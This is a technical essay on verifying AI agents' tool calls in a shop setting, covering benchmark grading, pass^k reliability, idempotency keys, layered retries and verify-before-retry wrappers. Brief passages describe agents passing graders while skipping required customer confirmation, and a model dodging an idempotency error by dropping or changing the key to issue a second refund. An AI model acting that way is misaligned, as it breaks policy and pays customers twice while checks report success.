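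Refunds and emails are poorly suited to reconciliation loops because each one adds to a history. Suppose the shop declared "order 1042 has one $40 refund" and left a loop to make that true. If the ledger takes a minute to show new entries, the loop will find no refund, issue one, check again, still find none, and issue another. A stale reading of the lamp's status would cause only an unnecessary write. A program also can't unsend a second confirmation email the way Kubernetes can stop a fourth web server. The shop can still test a refund's outcome by checking the state, but it can't safely keep issuing refunds until one appears.

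### Grading agents by the final state

Benchmark designers have to write the same kind of condition, with the advantage that they control the entire database. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of tau2-bench, simulates a retailer with 500 customers and 1,000 orders, and also has a smaller set of airline tasks. Each task has an instruction for the simulated customer and a list of the correct write calls, both hidden from the agent. After the conversation, a program compares the final database with the one those calls would produce. The agent scores 1 if the two are identical and its messages contain every figure the customer needed, and 0 otherwise.

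Comparing the whole database tests the postcondition and the frame condition together. A duplicate refund or a cancelled clock would both show up as differences. But the method works only if each task has exactly one correct final database. If an instruction did not specify a payment method, for example, the simulated customer might choose a different one each time. Yao and colleagues therefore revised their instructions repeatedly. They ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and examined those with few or no successes. A shop can't rewrite its customers' messages, so either its conditions must allow several outcomes or the agent must ask the customer for the missing details before the conditions can be completed.

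An agent can also break the rules and leave an identical database. Yao and colleagues note that an agent might process a return without the explicit customer confirmation that the retailer's policy requires and still receive a full score.

In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) added telecom tasks in which part of the state is on the customer's simulated phone. They built the tasks from small functions. One function creates a fault, such as turning on airplane mode, another fixes it, and a third asserts something about the final state, such as that the phone's service is "connected". Combinations of 15 groups of such faults gave 2,285 tasks, from which they selected 114. For each task, a program confirmed that the assertions held after the full solution and that the task did not count as solved any earlier. The second check is useful for any postcondition because it exposes conditions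 that are already true when the agent starts.

The telecom tasks are graded only by these assertions, so the grading is less strict than a comparison of databases. An agent that restored the customer's mobile data but also moved them to a more expensive plan would presumably pass.

AppWorld also uses assertions, but they cover unintended changes as well as task completion, according to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026). Its nine simulated apps have 457 functions that an agent can call and 101 database tables, according to *ProST* (2025), and its designers wrote the assertions for each task by hand. In one task, the agent has to request money from coworkers who have not paid their share of a dinner. Abrich reports that the tests check which tables changed, whether any old requests were edited or deleted, and whether the new requests match the expected shares. The tests didn't count the new requests,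 so a run that billed one coworker twice passed until Abrich added an assertion that each debtor received exactly one. A comparison of whole databases includes that count automatically, but anyone writing separate assertions has to remember to check it.

### Succeeding every time

A single graded run shows whether an agent can do a task, but not whether it can do it reliably. Yao and colleagues proposed a measure for this called pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that *k* independent attempts at the same task *all* succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an agent makes *n* attempts at a task and *c* of them succeed, the estimate for that task is

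C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *c*. An agent that succeeds in 6 attempts out of 8 has a pass^1 of 6/8, or 75%. Its pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%, and its pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. The older measure pass@k, common in tests of code generation, is the probability that *at least one* attempt succeeds, and for the same agent pass@2 is 96%. That suits a programmer who can run several candidate programs and keep the one that works. It's no use to a customer whose card the shop has refunded twice.

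Two agents with the same average can have a very different pass^k. Suppose one has a 75% chance of succeeding on each task, and another always succeeds on three quarters of the tasks and never on the rest. Both have a pass^1 of 75%, but the first has a pass^4 of 32% and the second has a pass^4 of 75%. The shop would much rather have the second agent, because staff could learn which requests it fails on and handle those themselves, while the first agent could fail on any request.

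In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on one attempt, and its pass^8, the chance of solving a task on all eight attempts, was about 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

Scores for single attempts have risen a lot since then. Codesota's *Tau2-Bench* page lists GLM-5 first for 2026 with 89.7% and Step-3.5-Flash second with 88.2%, but marks both figures as unverified. On the newer tau3-bench, MiMo-V2.5-Pro had the top score on LLM Stats' *TAU3-Bench* page in June 2026, with 72.9%, but the page covered only four models and all the results were self-reported.

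CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard*, from a benchmark of in-car assistants, is more informative about reliability because it gives scores for both one attempt and three. In the organisers' 2026 baseline runs, GPT-5.2 succeeded on 68% of single attempts and Claude Opus 4.6 on 67%. Over three attempts, pass^3 was 53% for GPT-5.2 and 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Both did worst on tasks that required resolving an ambiguity, with a pass^3 of 42% and 46% respectively. These models already have successors, but the gap between one attempt and three is large enough that a shop should ask for both figures before it relies on an agent.

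### Who writes the condition for a new request

Benchmark tasks come with their conditions. A customer's message doesn't, and the shop needs one before it can check anything.

In the most established solution, developers write conditions for each tool. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives every tool *t* a Hoare-style contract {*P*ₜ} *t* {*Q*ₜ}. The system keeps a record of trusted facts, each with a name, a value and a type. A tool can run only if its precondition *P*ₜ holds in that record. When the tool returns a result, a program tests the postcondition *Q*ₜ. If the result passes, the system adds it to the record; otherwise, it discards the result and tries another tool.

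On MCP-Universe, a benchmark that uses real online services, the contracts rejected 29.4% of attempted calls. Preconditions rejected 17.6%, most often because a call contained invented values, such as file identifiers that did not exist (8.4% of all attempted calls). Postconditions rejected the other 11.8%, more than half of them for empty results, which services often return with a success code. GPT-5.2's average success rate fell from 57.0% to 52.5% without the preconditions and to 46.2% without the postconditions.

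The gains come from small numbers of tasks. For example, ToolGate solved only two more of the benchmark's 33 repository-management tasks than the best rival method (45.5% against 39.4%). The paper's conclusion also describes ToolGate as an evaluation of when models should refuse to use tools, which doesn't match the system described in the rest of the paper. For both reasons, I treat the exact figures with some caution.

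ToolGate's postconditions test the reply that a tool returns. The reply is all the user wants from a search or a weather report, but a refund tool can return a well-formed reply while the ledger stays unchanged. Trying another tool after a failed check is also risky when tools have side effects. In one of the paper's examples, a weather service returns the temperature and conditions in New York, the contract rejects the reply because it lacks the humidity, and the system calls a second service. A second weather request is harmless, but if a refund service had paid the $40 and left one field out of its reply, the same procedure would discard the reply and look for another way to pay, which could refund the customer twice.

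A condition for a tool can establish that the service did what the agent asked, but not that the agent asked for the right thing, which depends on the customer's request. This limit applies even when the condition reads the system of record. For example, Mansoor and colleagues' postcondition for an invoice requires the amount in the stored row to equal the amount in the agent's call. If the agent enters $400 where the customer wrote $40, the row will match the call and the condition will hold.

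Templates deal with this for common requests. A developer can write the condition for "cancel item *i* of order *o* and refund its price" once, leaving *i* and *o* blank, and the check can take the price and the card from the snapshot. AppWorld's 750 tasks come from 250 such scenarios. The check can miss a mistake if the agent fills in the blanks, because an agent that misreads "lamp" as "clock" may supply the clock for both the refund call and the condition, and the check will then pass. Taking the values directly from the customer is safer, for instance through a form where they tick the item.

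When no template covers a request, a model could draft the condition. The closest evidence comes from *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows* (2025), in which Hsiao, Roberts and Smith gave agents a *task network*, a job broken into smaller steps, with a plain-language description of what should be true after each step. For example, after the step "choose a departing flight", the agent's notes should contain the number and cost of a flight that fits the request. When the agent considers a step finished, it requests verification. A language model then compares the relevant files with the description and either lets the agent move on or returns feedback.

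On 43 simplified travel-planning problems, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b never chose a correct outbound flight without a task network. With a network written by the researchers, it chose a correct outbound flight in 81.4% of cases, both flights correctly in 60.5%, and both flights and the hotel correctly in 39.5%. Human-written programs did the final grading. The results don't separate the effect of the checks from the effect of smaller steps. Without a network, gpt-oss-120b often got stuck reading the same two files repeatedly, and almost any list of steps would have helped with that. The verifier is also a language-model judge, which is a weak kind of check, although here it has a specific question and named files to read.

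Hsiao and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro write task networks for two puzzle-like domains, moving blocks and positioning military units. Agents did better with these networks than with none, but results were mixed compared with human-written ones. The researchers found that the model's networks were generally not specific enough. This would be a serious weakness in a shop, where a vague condition such as "the customer has received a refund" passes too easily.

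A shop can test a drafted condition before the agent does anything. The condition should be false in the current state, as in the telecom tasks. It should be true in a copy of the database where a developer has made the right changes by hand, and false in copies with a second refund or a cancelled clock. A separate model run should draft the condition from the customer's message alone, before the agent starts, so that it can't be fitted to what the agent does. These precautions won't catch a drafting model's misunderstanding of the customer, but a person often can, because "exactly one new $40 refund to the card ending 4417" is much quicker to read than a record of the agent's steps.

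### Requests with no testable end state

Some vague requests need only a number to become testable. "Make the checkout page faster" can be tested once someone decides that the page should load in under a second. Requests for information have a simple frame condition. If the customer asks only whether a refund has arrived, the agent should leave *S′* equal to *S*, and a program can test that even if it can't evaluate the answer.

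Suppose the customer service manager reads the draft confirmation for order 1042 and says, "Make this email friendlier." This outcome is harder to write as a testable condition. No database query will show whether the new version is friendlier, and a numerical threshold for friendliness would mostly measure how well the agent had learned to meet it. Someone has to read the email. A language model could give a first opinion, but the manager decides whether the email is friendlier.

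A program can still test a good deal around the edges:

- The text has changed, and the previous version is still available.
- The order number, the $40 and the name of the cancelled item appear exactly as before.
- The recipient and the links are the same.
- The email is still a draft, and the mail log contains no new message.

The test for exact figures is the one Yao and colleagues apply to an agent's messages, which must contain a string such as "54.04". The four tests can't catch every change of meaning. A friendlier draft that added "and your next order ships free" would pass all of them. But they catch a changed amount or an email sent too early, which would harm the shop more than a stiff tone, and the manager then has only the wording to judge.

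## Operations that can be repeated without a second effect

The shop can't keep requesting refunds until one appears in the ledger, because each request may pay out another $40. Yet programs routinely resend a request when no reply arrives, and they often can't tell whether the service acted on the first copy. Engineers make repeats safe by designing *idempotent* operations, which leave the same state whether a service carries them out once or several times.

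In mathematics, a function *f* is idempotent if

*f*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*)

for every *x*. The absolute value is the example in Jessitron's *Idempotence in math and computing* (2013): |−3| is 3, and |3| is still 3. Jessitron also complains that programmers use the word inconsistently, because the mathematical definition only fits functions that accept their own output as input. The two meanings agree if *x* is the system state and *f* is the change that an operation makes to it.

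Suppose a customer has $100 of store credit. "Set the balance to 60" and "subtract 40" both leave $60 the first time. Repeating the first still leaves $60, but repeating the second leaves $20. Likewise, cancelling the lamp in order 1042 is idempotent, but refunding it is not.

A refund becomes idempotent once it has a fixed identifier. If the ledger is a set *R* and the refund is an element *r*, then (*R* ∪ {*r*}) ∪ {*r*} = *R* ∪ {*r*}, because a set can't contain the same element twice. The request changes from "refund $40" to "make refund 7f3a, for $40, unless it is already in the ledger".

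The definition covers only the state that *x* includes, so it leaves out other effects that matter to the shop. Mougin (2013) pointed out on the HTTP working group's mailing list that an operation may be idempotent for the server but not for the rest of the world. If the order service emails the customer whenever it receives a cancellation, a second request to cancel the lamp sends a second email, even though the lamp is already cancelled.

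Idempotency guarantees that a repeated request is harmless only if nothing else happens between the two copies. The blog post *Faux idempotence* warns that an attempt to apply a change X twice usually turns into X, Y, X, where Y is someone else's change. Suppose a shop sets a customer's balance to $60, the customer spends $10, and a delayed copy of the first request then arrives. The balance goes back to $60, which is $10 too much. In symbols, *f*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) does not imply *f*(*g*(*f*(*x*))) = *g*(*f*(*x*)), where *f* is the repeated change and *g* is the one that comes between.

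### The rules for web requests

Most tool calls reach a service as HTTP requests, and every HTTP request has a method. GET reads something, PUT replaces whatever is stored at an address, and DELETE removes it. POST hands the service data to process, for example to create a refund. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) summarises the current rules, under which GET, HEAD, OPTIONS, PUT and DELETE are idempotent, while POST and PATCH (a partial update) are not. Idempotency concerns only the effect the client intended, so a server may log every copy of a request separately and still follow the rules.

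A client may automatically repeat an idempotent request if the connection fails before the client can read the reply. It should not automatically repeat a POST unless it can tell that the particular operation is idempotent or that the server never applied the first request.

Under the rules, repeating a request leaves the system in the same state, but the reply may differ. The first request to delete a draft email may return a success code, and the second may return "404 Not Found" because the draft is already gone. A programmer will probably guess what happened, but an agent may take the 404 for a failure and tell the customer that it couldn't delete the draft, or start looking for another draft to delete.

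An HTTP method is also just a label that the service's developer chose, so it doesn't guarantee what a request does. Some websites delete a page when a browser opens a link ending in "do=delete", even though this sends a GET request, which should be harmless. An agent that follows links to explore such a site could delete all its pages.

### How a server handles an idempotency key

Refund services usually offer POST, so they need another way to recognise a repeat. The client generates an *idempotency key*, typically a long random string, and sends it with the request. If no reply comes, the client sends the same request with the same key. For the $40 refund, a server that follows the draft by Jena and colleagues could work like this:

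1. If the request has no key and the operation requires one, return error 400.
2. Look up the key together with the client's identity. Without the identity, someone who guessed another client's key could obtain that client's stored reply.
3. If the key is new, start a database transaction, a group of writes that the database applies completely or not at all. Inside it, save the key and a *fingerprint* of the request, add the refund to the ledger, and save the reply. Then commit the transaction and send the reply.
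4. If the key exists, compare fingerprints. A fingerprint is a checksum of the whole request or of chosen fields, such as the order number and amount. If the stored request was for $40 and the new one is for $400, return error 422 and pay nothing.
5. If the fingerprints match and the refund is complete, return the saved reply.
6. If they match but the first copy is still running, return error 409, so that the client waits and tries again.
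7. Delete the key after a published period.

The transaction in step 3 prevents two errors. If the server saved the refund first and the key in a separate write, a crash between the two would leave a refund with no key, and the retry would issue a second refund. If it saved the key first, a crash would leave a key with no refund, and the customer might never get the money.

A lookup alone doesn't stop two simultaneous copies of a request from both paying, because each can look for the key and find nothing before the other saves it. The database therefore has to enforce that each key exists only once, so that the second attempt to save it fails or waits. *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns*, part of Amazon Web Services' guidance for agent developers, recommends looking for a saved result, running the operation if there is none, and then recording the result with a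 *conditional write*, which creates a record only if none exists. Taken literally, this order is risky because two parallel copies could both pay the refund before one of them failed to create its record, so the server should claim the key before it runs the operation.

A transaction also covers only one database, and the shop's refund service probably has to ask a card processor to move the money. The service can save the key as "in progress", call the processor, and then save the result. If it crashes after the call but before saving the result, the record stays "in progress" and doesn't show whether the money moved. AWS advises passing the key on to external systems that accept one, and the service can then safely repeat its call to the processor. Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that repeating a request with the same key until a reply arrives produces exactly one effect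 if the service executes each key at most once and returns the original outcome for repeats. The processor must also meet this condition for the repeated call to be safe.

### Replies, expiry and a missing standard

Services differ in what they return for a repeated request. Li writes that the payment company Stripe returns the original charge if the parameters match and rejects the request if they don't. The current draft by Jena and colleagues is less strict, requiring only that the reply be consistent with the request having been completed as the user intended. The working group is still discussing that wording.

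Whether a service replays saved replies matters most when the first attempt failed. Suppose a refund service replays them and has saved a failure that occurred because the card processor was down. It will return that failure every time the client retries with the same key, even after the processor has recovered. The client then needs a new key, but switching keys is safe only if the failure shows that no money moved. A developer who connects an agent to a payment service should find out which failures the service saves.

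Once the server has deleted an expired idempotency key, it treats a retry as a new request. If the service keeps keys for 24 hours and a job stalls on Friday after refunding order 1042, a retry on Monday will issue a second refund. Automatic retries should stop before the key expires, and after that someone has to check the ledger for the refund.

There is still no finished standard for any of this. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on HTTP APIs that is drafting a specification for the Idempotency-Key header. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025), the October 2025 version of the draft, expired on 18 April 2026. Version 08, which is still a work in progress, followed on 22 October 2026 and will expire on 25 April 2027 unless the group replaces or publishes it.

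Payment companies differ in how they accept idempotency keys. Stripe, Adyen and Worldpay use a header called Idempotency-Key, PayPal uses PayPal-Request-Id, and Square recommends a field in the request body. Servers generally ignore headers they don't recognise, so a tool that sends PayPal a key in an Idempotency-Key header will probably get a normal success code but no protection against duplicates. Nobody will notice until a reply is lost and the tool retries the request. Jena and colleagues warn that a client can't assume a server will act on a key unless it already knows that the server does so.

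### Constraints and version tags

A shop can get some of the same protection from a *uniqueness constraint* in its own database, which is a rule that no two rows may have the same value in a given column or combination of columns. If the refunds table allows only one refund per order item, the database rejects a second refund for the lamp, even if the request comes from a different program or carries a different key.

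The choice of columns determines which legitimate refunds the rule blocks. A rule of one refund per order would block a later refund for the clock, and a rule of one refund per order and amount would block it if the clock also cost $40. One refund per item is better, but it prevents refunding half the price now and the other half later. The rejected retry also produces the error "this refund already exists". The tool should translate this into something like "the lamp's refund was already in the ledger" so that the agent doesn't report a failure.

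A conditional write with a *version tag* keeps an agent from updating a record that someone else has changed since the agent read it. When the agent reads order 1042, the reply includes a tag, say version 7, called an ETag in HTTP. The agent's tool then sends "cancel the lamp, if the order is still at version 7", with the tag in the If-Match header. The server cancels the lamp and moves the order to version 8. A repeat of the same request fails because the order is no longer at version 7.

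This also stops the X, Y, X sequence. If the customer changes their mind and a support employee restores the lamp, the order moves to version 9, so a delayed copy of the cancellation can't cancel the lamp again. An unconditional "set the status to cancelled" would cancel it again, even though that operation is idempotent.

The failure may mean, though, either that the agent's first request succeeded or that someone else changed the order first. The tool has to read the order again to tell which. It must not just fetch the new tag and resend the cancellation, because that would remove the protection.

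### When several layers retry

An ordinary program usually has one or two places where a retry can start, but an agent's refund call may pass through four. The HTTP client may resend a request after a broken connection. The *tool wrapper*, the program that turns the model's tool call into an HTTP request, may try again after an error. The model may receive the message "request timed out" and call the tool again. The agent may also run under a *workflow engine*, a program that runs the steps of a job and restarts the job after a crash.

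Because these retries multiply, one intended refund can become 3⁴ = 81 requests if each of the four layers makes up to three attempts. In the worst case, where the service pays every time but every reply gets lost, the customer would receive $3,240. Few shops would let that happen, but two or three refunds can easily go out. In Li's experiments, hidden retries in the client cut the share of tasks done exactly once from 72% to 50%.

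An idempotency key prevents a second effect only if the retry reuses the same key. If a tool wrapper creates a new key for each tool call, the HTTP client's retries and the wrapper's own retries reuse that key. But if the model retries a payment by calling the tool again, the wrapper creates another key and the service makes the payment again. The highest layer that can retry therefore has to create the key, and every layer below has to pass it on unchanged.

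An HTTP client retries by resending the same bytes, but a model generates its second call afresh. It may write "40.00" where it first wrote "40", or change the reason from "lamp cancelled" to "customer no longer wants the lamp". If the wrapper attaches the original key, a strict server will detect a different fingerprint and return error 422. That prevents a second refund, but the model then receives a message that the key is already in use, and it may try to get round the error by omitting the key or using a new one, which could issue the second refund after all. It's safer for the wrapper to save the first request and resend exactly that.

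### Three ways to make the key for order 1042

Random keys work only if they are saved between attempts. Developers therefore often compute the key from the request with a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string. The same text always produces the same string, and it is very rare for two different texts to share one.

The simplest version is a hash of the arguments,

*k* = *H*(job, tool, arguments).

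AWS recommends a similar idempotency key, a hash of the workflow's identifier, the task type and the request body. It says that most teams go wrong by using timestamps or random identifiers generated at retry time.

Some developers want an identical request to count as new if it comes much later, so they add the time to the hash, rounded down to a bucket of length *T*:

*k* = *H*(job, tool, arguments, ⌊*t*/*T*⌋).

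In the third option, the workflow assigns a key to each *intended effect*. Before the agent makes its first call, the workflow saves three rows, each with a random key: cancel the lamp, refund the lamp, and send the confirmation. The wrapper attaches the refund row's key to every attempt at that refund.

The table shows how many refunds the customer would receive, assuming that the service honours keys and that a wrapper resends the saved request when the key belongs to an intended effect.

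| What happens | Refunds wanted | Hash of the arguments | Hash with a 10-minute bucket | One key per intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model repeats the call exactly, 30 seconds later | 1 | 1 | 1, or 2 if a new bucket has begun | 1 |
| The model repeats the call with a reworded reason | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| The clock also costs $40, and the customer cancels it a minute later in the same job | 2 | 1 | 1, or 2 if a new bucket has begun | 2 |
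| The workflow engine restarts the job after an hour, with the same job number and arguments | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The time bucket does worst. If the first attempt comes at a random moment and the retry follows after a delay *d* shorter than the bucket length *T*, the probability that they fall into different buckets is *d*/*T*. For a 30-second delay and a 10-minute bucket, that is 5%. A longer bucket lowers the risk of a double refund but increases the risk of suppressing a legitimate one, because the time between two requests doesn't determine whether they have the same purpose. The fault is also hard to find in testing because most retries work.

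A plain hash can be partly repaired. If the developer leaves out the reason and writes the amount in cents, rewording no longer changes the hash. Adding the item number gives the lamp's refund a different hash from the clock's. The hash is then computed from exactly what identifies the intended effect. It differs little from a key that the workflow assigns, and both require the developer to work out what makes two refunds different.

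Assigned keys depend on a good list of intended effects. For a common request, the template that supplies the postcondition can also supply the list's rows. If the model writes the list, the workflow must save it before the first call and reload it after a crash, because a model that plans the job again may produce new rows with new keys. The model shouldn't handle the keys. When Li offered keys on every write, all the remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key out of the first attempt or changed it on the retry.

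Idempotency keys don't prevent the service from paying the same refund twice if the customer requests it in two separate chats. Each chat creates its own job, row and key, so the refund service treats the requests as two intended refunds. The uniqueness constraint on the lamp would block the second one, which is a good reason to use both the constraint and the keys.

### What happens when servers ignore keys

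Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, measured how much idempotency keys help agents when only some services honour them. Their benchmark has 36 workflows in areas such as payments, databases and messaging, and they used 12 of these in the main test. They ran each workflow in pairs from the same random seed. One run went normally, while in the other the service carried out a change but its reply never reached the agent. A program then checked the final state and the log of effects for anything missing or duplicated.

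Across 2,880 pairs, the agents completed 83.54% of the normal runs. When the reply was lost, they recovered in only 46.72% of the cases they could complete normally. An agent that simply retried produced duplicate effects in 53.33% of trials. Attaching a key to every write reduced that rate only to 45.42%.

Plain retrying produced 512 duplicates in 960 trials. Adding keys reduced the number to 436, because only three of the 12 endpoints (the addresses that accept a given kind of request) honoured them. Keys eliminated all 76 duplicates on two payment endpoints, 48 for subscription renewals and 28 for wire transfers. Another three endpoints were safe without keys, because a repeat overwrote the same value or violated a uniqueness constraint. The remaining six had no protection, and keys did not reduce their 436 duplicates.

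A constraint can prevent a second effect without ensuring that the agent carries on correctly afterwards. When agents retried a change to a database's structure, the database rejected every duplicate, but the agents recovered in only 52.1% of cases.

The main test used two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, so Sah and colleagues repeated it with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. These completed 79.20% of normal runs but recovered in only 21.48% of cases with plain retries and 33.20% with keys. The small models recovered more often, in 42.77% and 53.49% of cases. Sah and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it suggests that more capable models won't solve the problem by themselves.

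The researchers then made all 12 endpoints honour keys. Recovery rose to 97.24%, and none of the 960 trials produced a duplicate. Of the 21 remaining failures, 17 happened because the model returned an empty or invalid response before calling any tool, and the other four came from malformed calls later in the job.

The timing of the fault also matters. When it occurred before the service had changed anything, plain retrying recovered in 78.44% of cases and created no duplicates in workflows that the agent could complete normally. Agents with keys recovered in none of the 315 cases where the fault occurred halfway through a compound operation. A key identifies one call, and the server can't use it to finish or undo a half-finished operation unless someone has programmed it to.

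The difference in recovery between keys and plain retries in the main test was not statistically significant. The thousands of runs covered only 12 workflows, and all the services were simulated. The paper also contains careless inconsistencies, such as listing one payments task as a wire transfer in one table and a dispute refund in another. The result for full key support is large enough to be credible despite these problems, but the overall duplicate rates depend heavily on which endpoints the researchers included.

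The benchmark's keys were hashes of the task, the tool and the arguments, on the assumption that identical calls within a task are always meant to make one change. That assumption would be false for a workflow like the one with two $40 refunds.

### Whether to trust a tool's label

Developers need to know which tools an agent can safely retry. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's author annotate it with hints, including that it is read-only, destructive or idempotent. The author uses *idempotentHint* to claim that repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect.

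A hint doesn't make the service detect repeated requests, and it may be wrong. The author may have misunderstood the service, the service may have changed, or the author may have considered the ledger and forgotten the email that goes out with each refund. Wrongly including the hint is much more harmful than wrongly omitting it, because a retry can then refund the customer twice, whereas without the hint the agent only forgoes a retry and perhaps asks a person for help. A client can therefore reasonably act on a warning from an unknown author, but it shouldn't retry a payment just because the tool is labelled idempotent.

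A yes-or-no hint is also too simple for many services. The refund tool may be idempotent only with a key, only for 24 hours, and only if the order number and amount stay the same. In Li's simulated services, each tool has a fuller description in the same style, which also names the fields that identify a write's purpose and the query that shows whether it took effect. The recovery programs can read this description, but the model never receives it.

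The shop can test the refund tool in a copy of its systems. It sends a refund request, saves the state, sends the same request again and compares the new state with the saved one. It should then try sending two copies at the same moment, a copy with a reworded reason, and a copy after the idempotency key has expired. Each time, it should count the refunds and emails. The shop needs to repeat these tests whenever the tool or the refund service changes.

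## Finding out what happened when the reply is lost or late

Idempotency keys help only where services support them. Li simulated six services based on common production systems, and only two of their eleven kinds of non-idempotent write accept a key. Suppose the shop's refund service doesn't accept keys. The agent requests the $40 refund for order 1042, and its tool reports a timeout 30 seconds later.

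When an agent's request to refund a customer times out, the outcome is *ambiguous* because the timeout could have any of three causes. The network may have dropped the request, so the service never paid the refund. The service may have paid it, but the network dropped the reply. Or the request may still be in a queue, and the refund will go through after the agent has stopped waiting, which is called a *late commit*. Sending the request again is right in the first case, but it pays the customer twice in the other two.

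### More messages don't remove the doubt

A thought experiment from the 1970s, the *two generals problem*, shows why the agent and the service can't confirm everything to each other. Two armies camp on opposite sides of a city and will win only if they attack together. Their generals can communicate only through messengers, whom the defenders may capture. The first general proposes an attack at nine but won't attack alone, so he needs a confirmation. The second general sends one but doesn't know whether it arrived, so he needs a confirmation too. If the first general sends it, he again doesn't know whether his message arrived.

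If any fixed exchange of messages guaranteed a joint attack, there would be a shortest one that did. The general who sends its last message can't tell whether it arrives, so he attacks whether or not it does. Because the attack must be joint, the other general must also attack either way. The last message is therefore unnecessary, and a shorter exchange would have worked, which contradicts the assumption that this one was the shortest. The shortest exchange can't be empty either, because without any messages the generals can't agree on a time.

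The agent and the refund service have the same problem as the generals, because whichever of them sends the last message can't know that it arrived. But unlike the generals, the service can act without knowing whether its reply was received, so it can pay the refund anyway. The agent doesn't need to know the outcome by a fixed hour and can ask again later. The practical questions are how much a later answer proves and what the agent can safely do in the meantime.

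### At most once, at least once, exactly once

*Implementing Remote Procedure Calls* (Birrell and Nelson, 1984) describes software that lets a program run a procedure on another computer. If a call returns, the software guarantees that the procedure has run precisely once. If the caller gets an error instead, the procedure has run once or not at all, and "the user is not told which".

Each call carried an identifier containing the calling machine, the calling process and a number that rose with every call. The caller's software resent the call until it received an acknowledgement. The server stored the latest number from each process and discarded any call whose number was not higher. It could delete this record after about five idle minutes, when late copies were no longer expected.

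This works much like an idempotency key that expires. If a program responds to the error by making a new call, that call gets a new number, so the program loses the protection.

Engineers distinguish three guarantees:

- *At most once*: the operation takes effect once or not at all. University of Washington lecture slides put Birrell and Nelson's protocol in this class.
- *At least once*: the sender repeats the request until it receives an acknowledgement, so the operation may take effect several times.
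- *Exactly once*: the operation takes effect one time, even when messages get lost.

A sender can't guarantee that a request arrives exactly once over a network that loses messages, but it can get exactly one effect by repeating the request if the service ignores the repeats. Li also counts effects that were later reversed, because a customer who was refunded for a double charge was still charged twice. Checking only the final balance would miss that.

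Birrell and Nelson set no time limit on a call, a choice few agent developers would copy. The caller kept waiting as long as the other machine answered periodic probes, even if the program there was stuck in a loop. A time limit keeps the agent from hanging, but the agent may then give up on a refund that the service is still processing normally.

### Reading back too soon

After a timeout, the agent can run a query to look for the refund. This *read-back* can return old data because many services keep several copies of their records and update them one after another. Under *eventual consistency*, every copy will return the latest value once updates have stopped for long enough, but a read soon after a write may return the previous value. Under *strong consistency*, a read reflects every write that has committed.

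If a copy of the data lags by λ, a read at time *t* shows only what had committed before *t* − λ. Suppose the service pays the refund 5 seconds after the request, and the agent reads a copy of the ledger that lags by two minutes. The agent won't find the refund until 125 seconds after the request. Search indexes and sent-mail folders often lag like this. In Li's simulated services, the ticket search and the Sent folder are two minutes behind, and one social network's list of posts is three minutes behind.

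The shop can avoid stale reads by querying the main copy of the ledger, but that doesn't prevent late commits, because even an up-to-date ledger has no entry for a refund still in a queue.

### Verify before retry

Mansoor and colleagues wrote a tool wrapper that checks the state before it sends anything again. It works as follows:

1. Send the request with an idempotency key.
2. If the reply clearly reports success or failure, return that result.
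3. If the reply is ambiguous, wait briefly and run a state check.
4. If the check returns *true*, the postcondition holds, so return success.
5. If it returns *false*, the effect is missing, so send the request again with the same key.
6. If it returns *unknown*, the evidence is inconclusive, so start another round without resending.
7. After the last permitted round, return failure.

Without the answer "unknown", a check would have to treat an unreadable ledger as a missing refund. But if every check returns "unknown", the wrapper in the printed algorithm returns "failure", just as it does when the service refuses a refund, so the agent may tell the customer that a refund failed when it went through. With the single retry that the experiments allowed, the printed loop also ends immediately after resending the request, so it would report even a successful retry as a failure. The experimental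 code presumably handles this differently. A developer who copies the algorithm should add a final check and a separate "unknown" result.

Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper in a simulated environment with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. They ran each combination of task, fault level and method 25 times, for 300 runs in total. At the highest fault level, a request had a 35% chance of timing out after it was sent, and a change had a 25% chance of being slow to appear. One task was to create a customer record, activate it and send one welcome message. The wrapper reduced the share of runs with a duplicate effect from 72% to 20% and raised task success from 64% to 100%. On an invoice task, it reduced duplicates from 76% to 20%, while success was close to 100% with or without it.

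These differences are large, but each cell had only 25 runs, so 72% and 20% are 18 runs and 5 runs. The comparison agent was also unusually careless, because its prompt told it to retry without checking and to leave out keys. The paper describes the reduction in duplicates as significant in every setting, but its table gives *p*-values of 0.0502 and 0.0622 for the customer task at low and medium fault levels. A run could also count as successful despite a duplicate, as did a fifth of the runs behind the wrapped agent's 100% success rate.

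A separate experiment, run only on the customer task at the medium fault level, compared the full method with a version that checked the state but never retried.

| Method | Task success | Runs with duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without checking | 58% | 42% |
| Check, never retry | 80% | 20% |
| Check, then retry if the effect is missing | 72% | 28% |

Leaving the retry out of verify-before-retry gave slightly better results, though the eight-point gap may be chance (in a cell of 25 runs, it would be two runs). The success and duplicate rates add up to 100% for each method, which suggests that nearly every failed run failed because of a duplicate rather than unfinished work. In this simulator, the action seems usually to have taken effect before an ambiguous reply, so refusing to retry left almost no work undone. On a network that often drops requests before they arrive, refusing to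 retry would leave customers without their refunds.

The version that never retried still produced duplicates in 20% of runs, most likely because the model called the tool again after the wrapper reported failure. The second call may have had a new key, since the wrapper's keys include a time bucket.

### Two proofs about late requests

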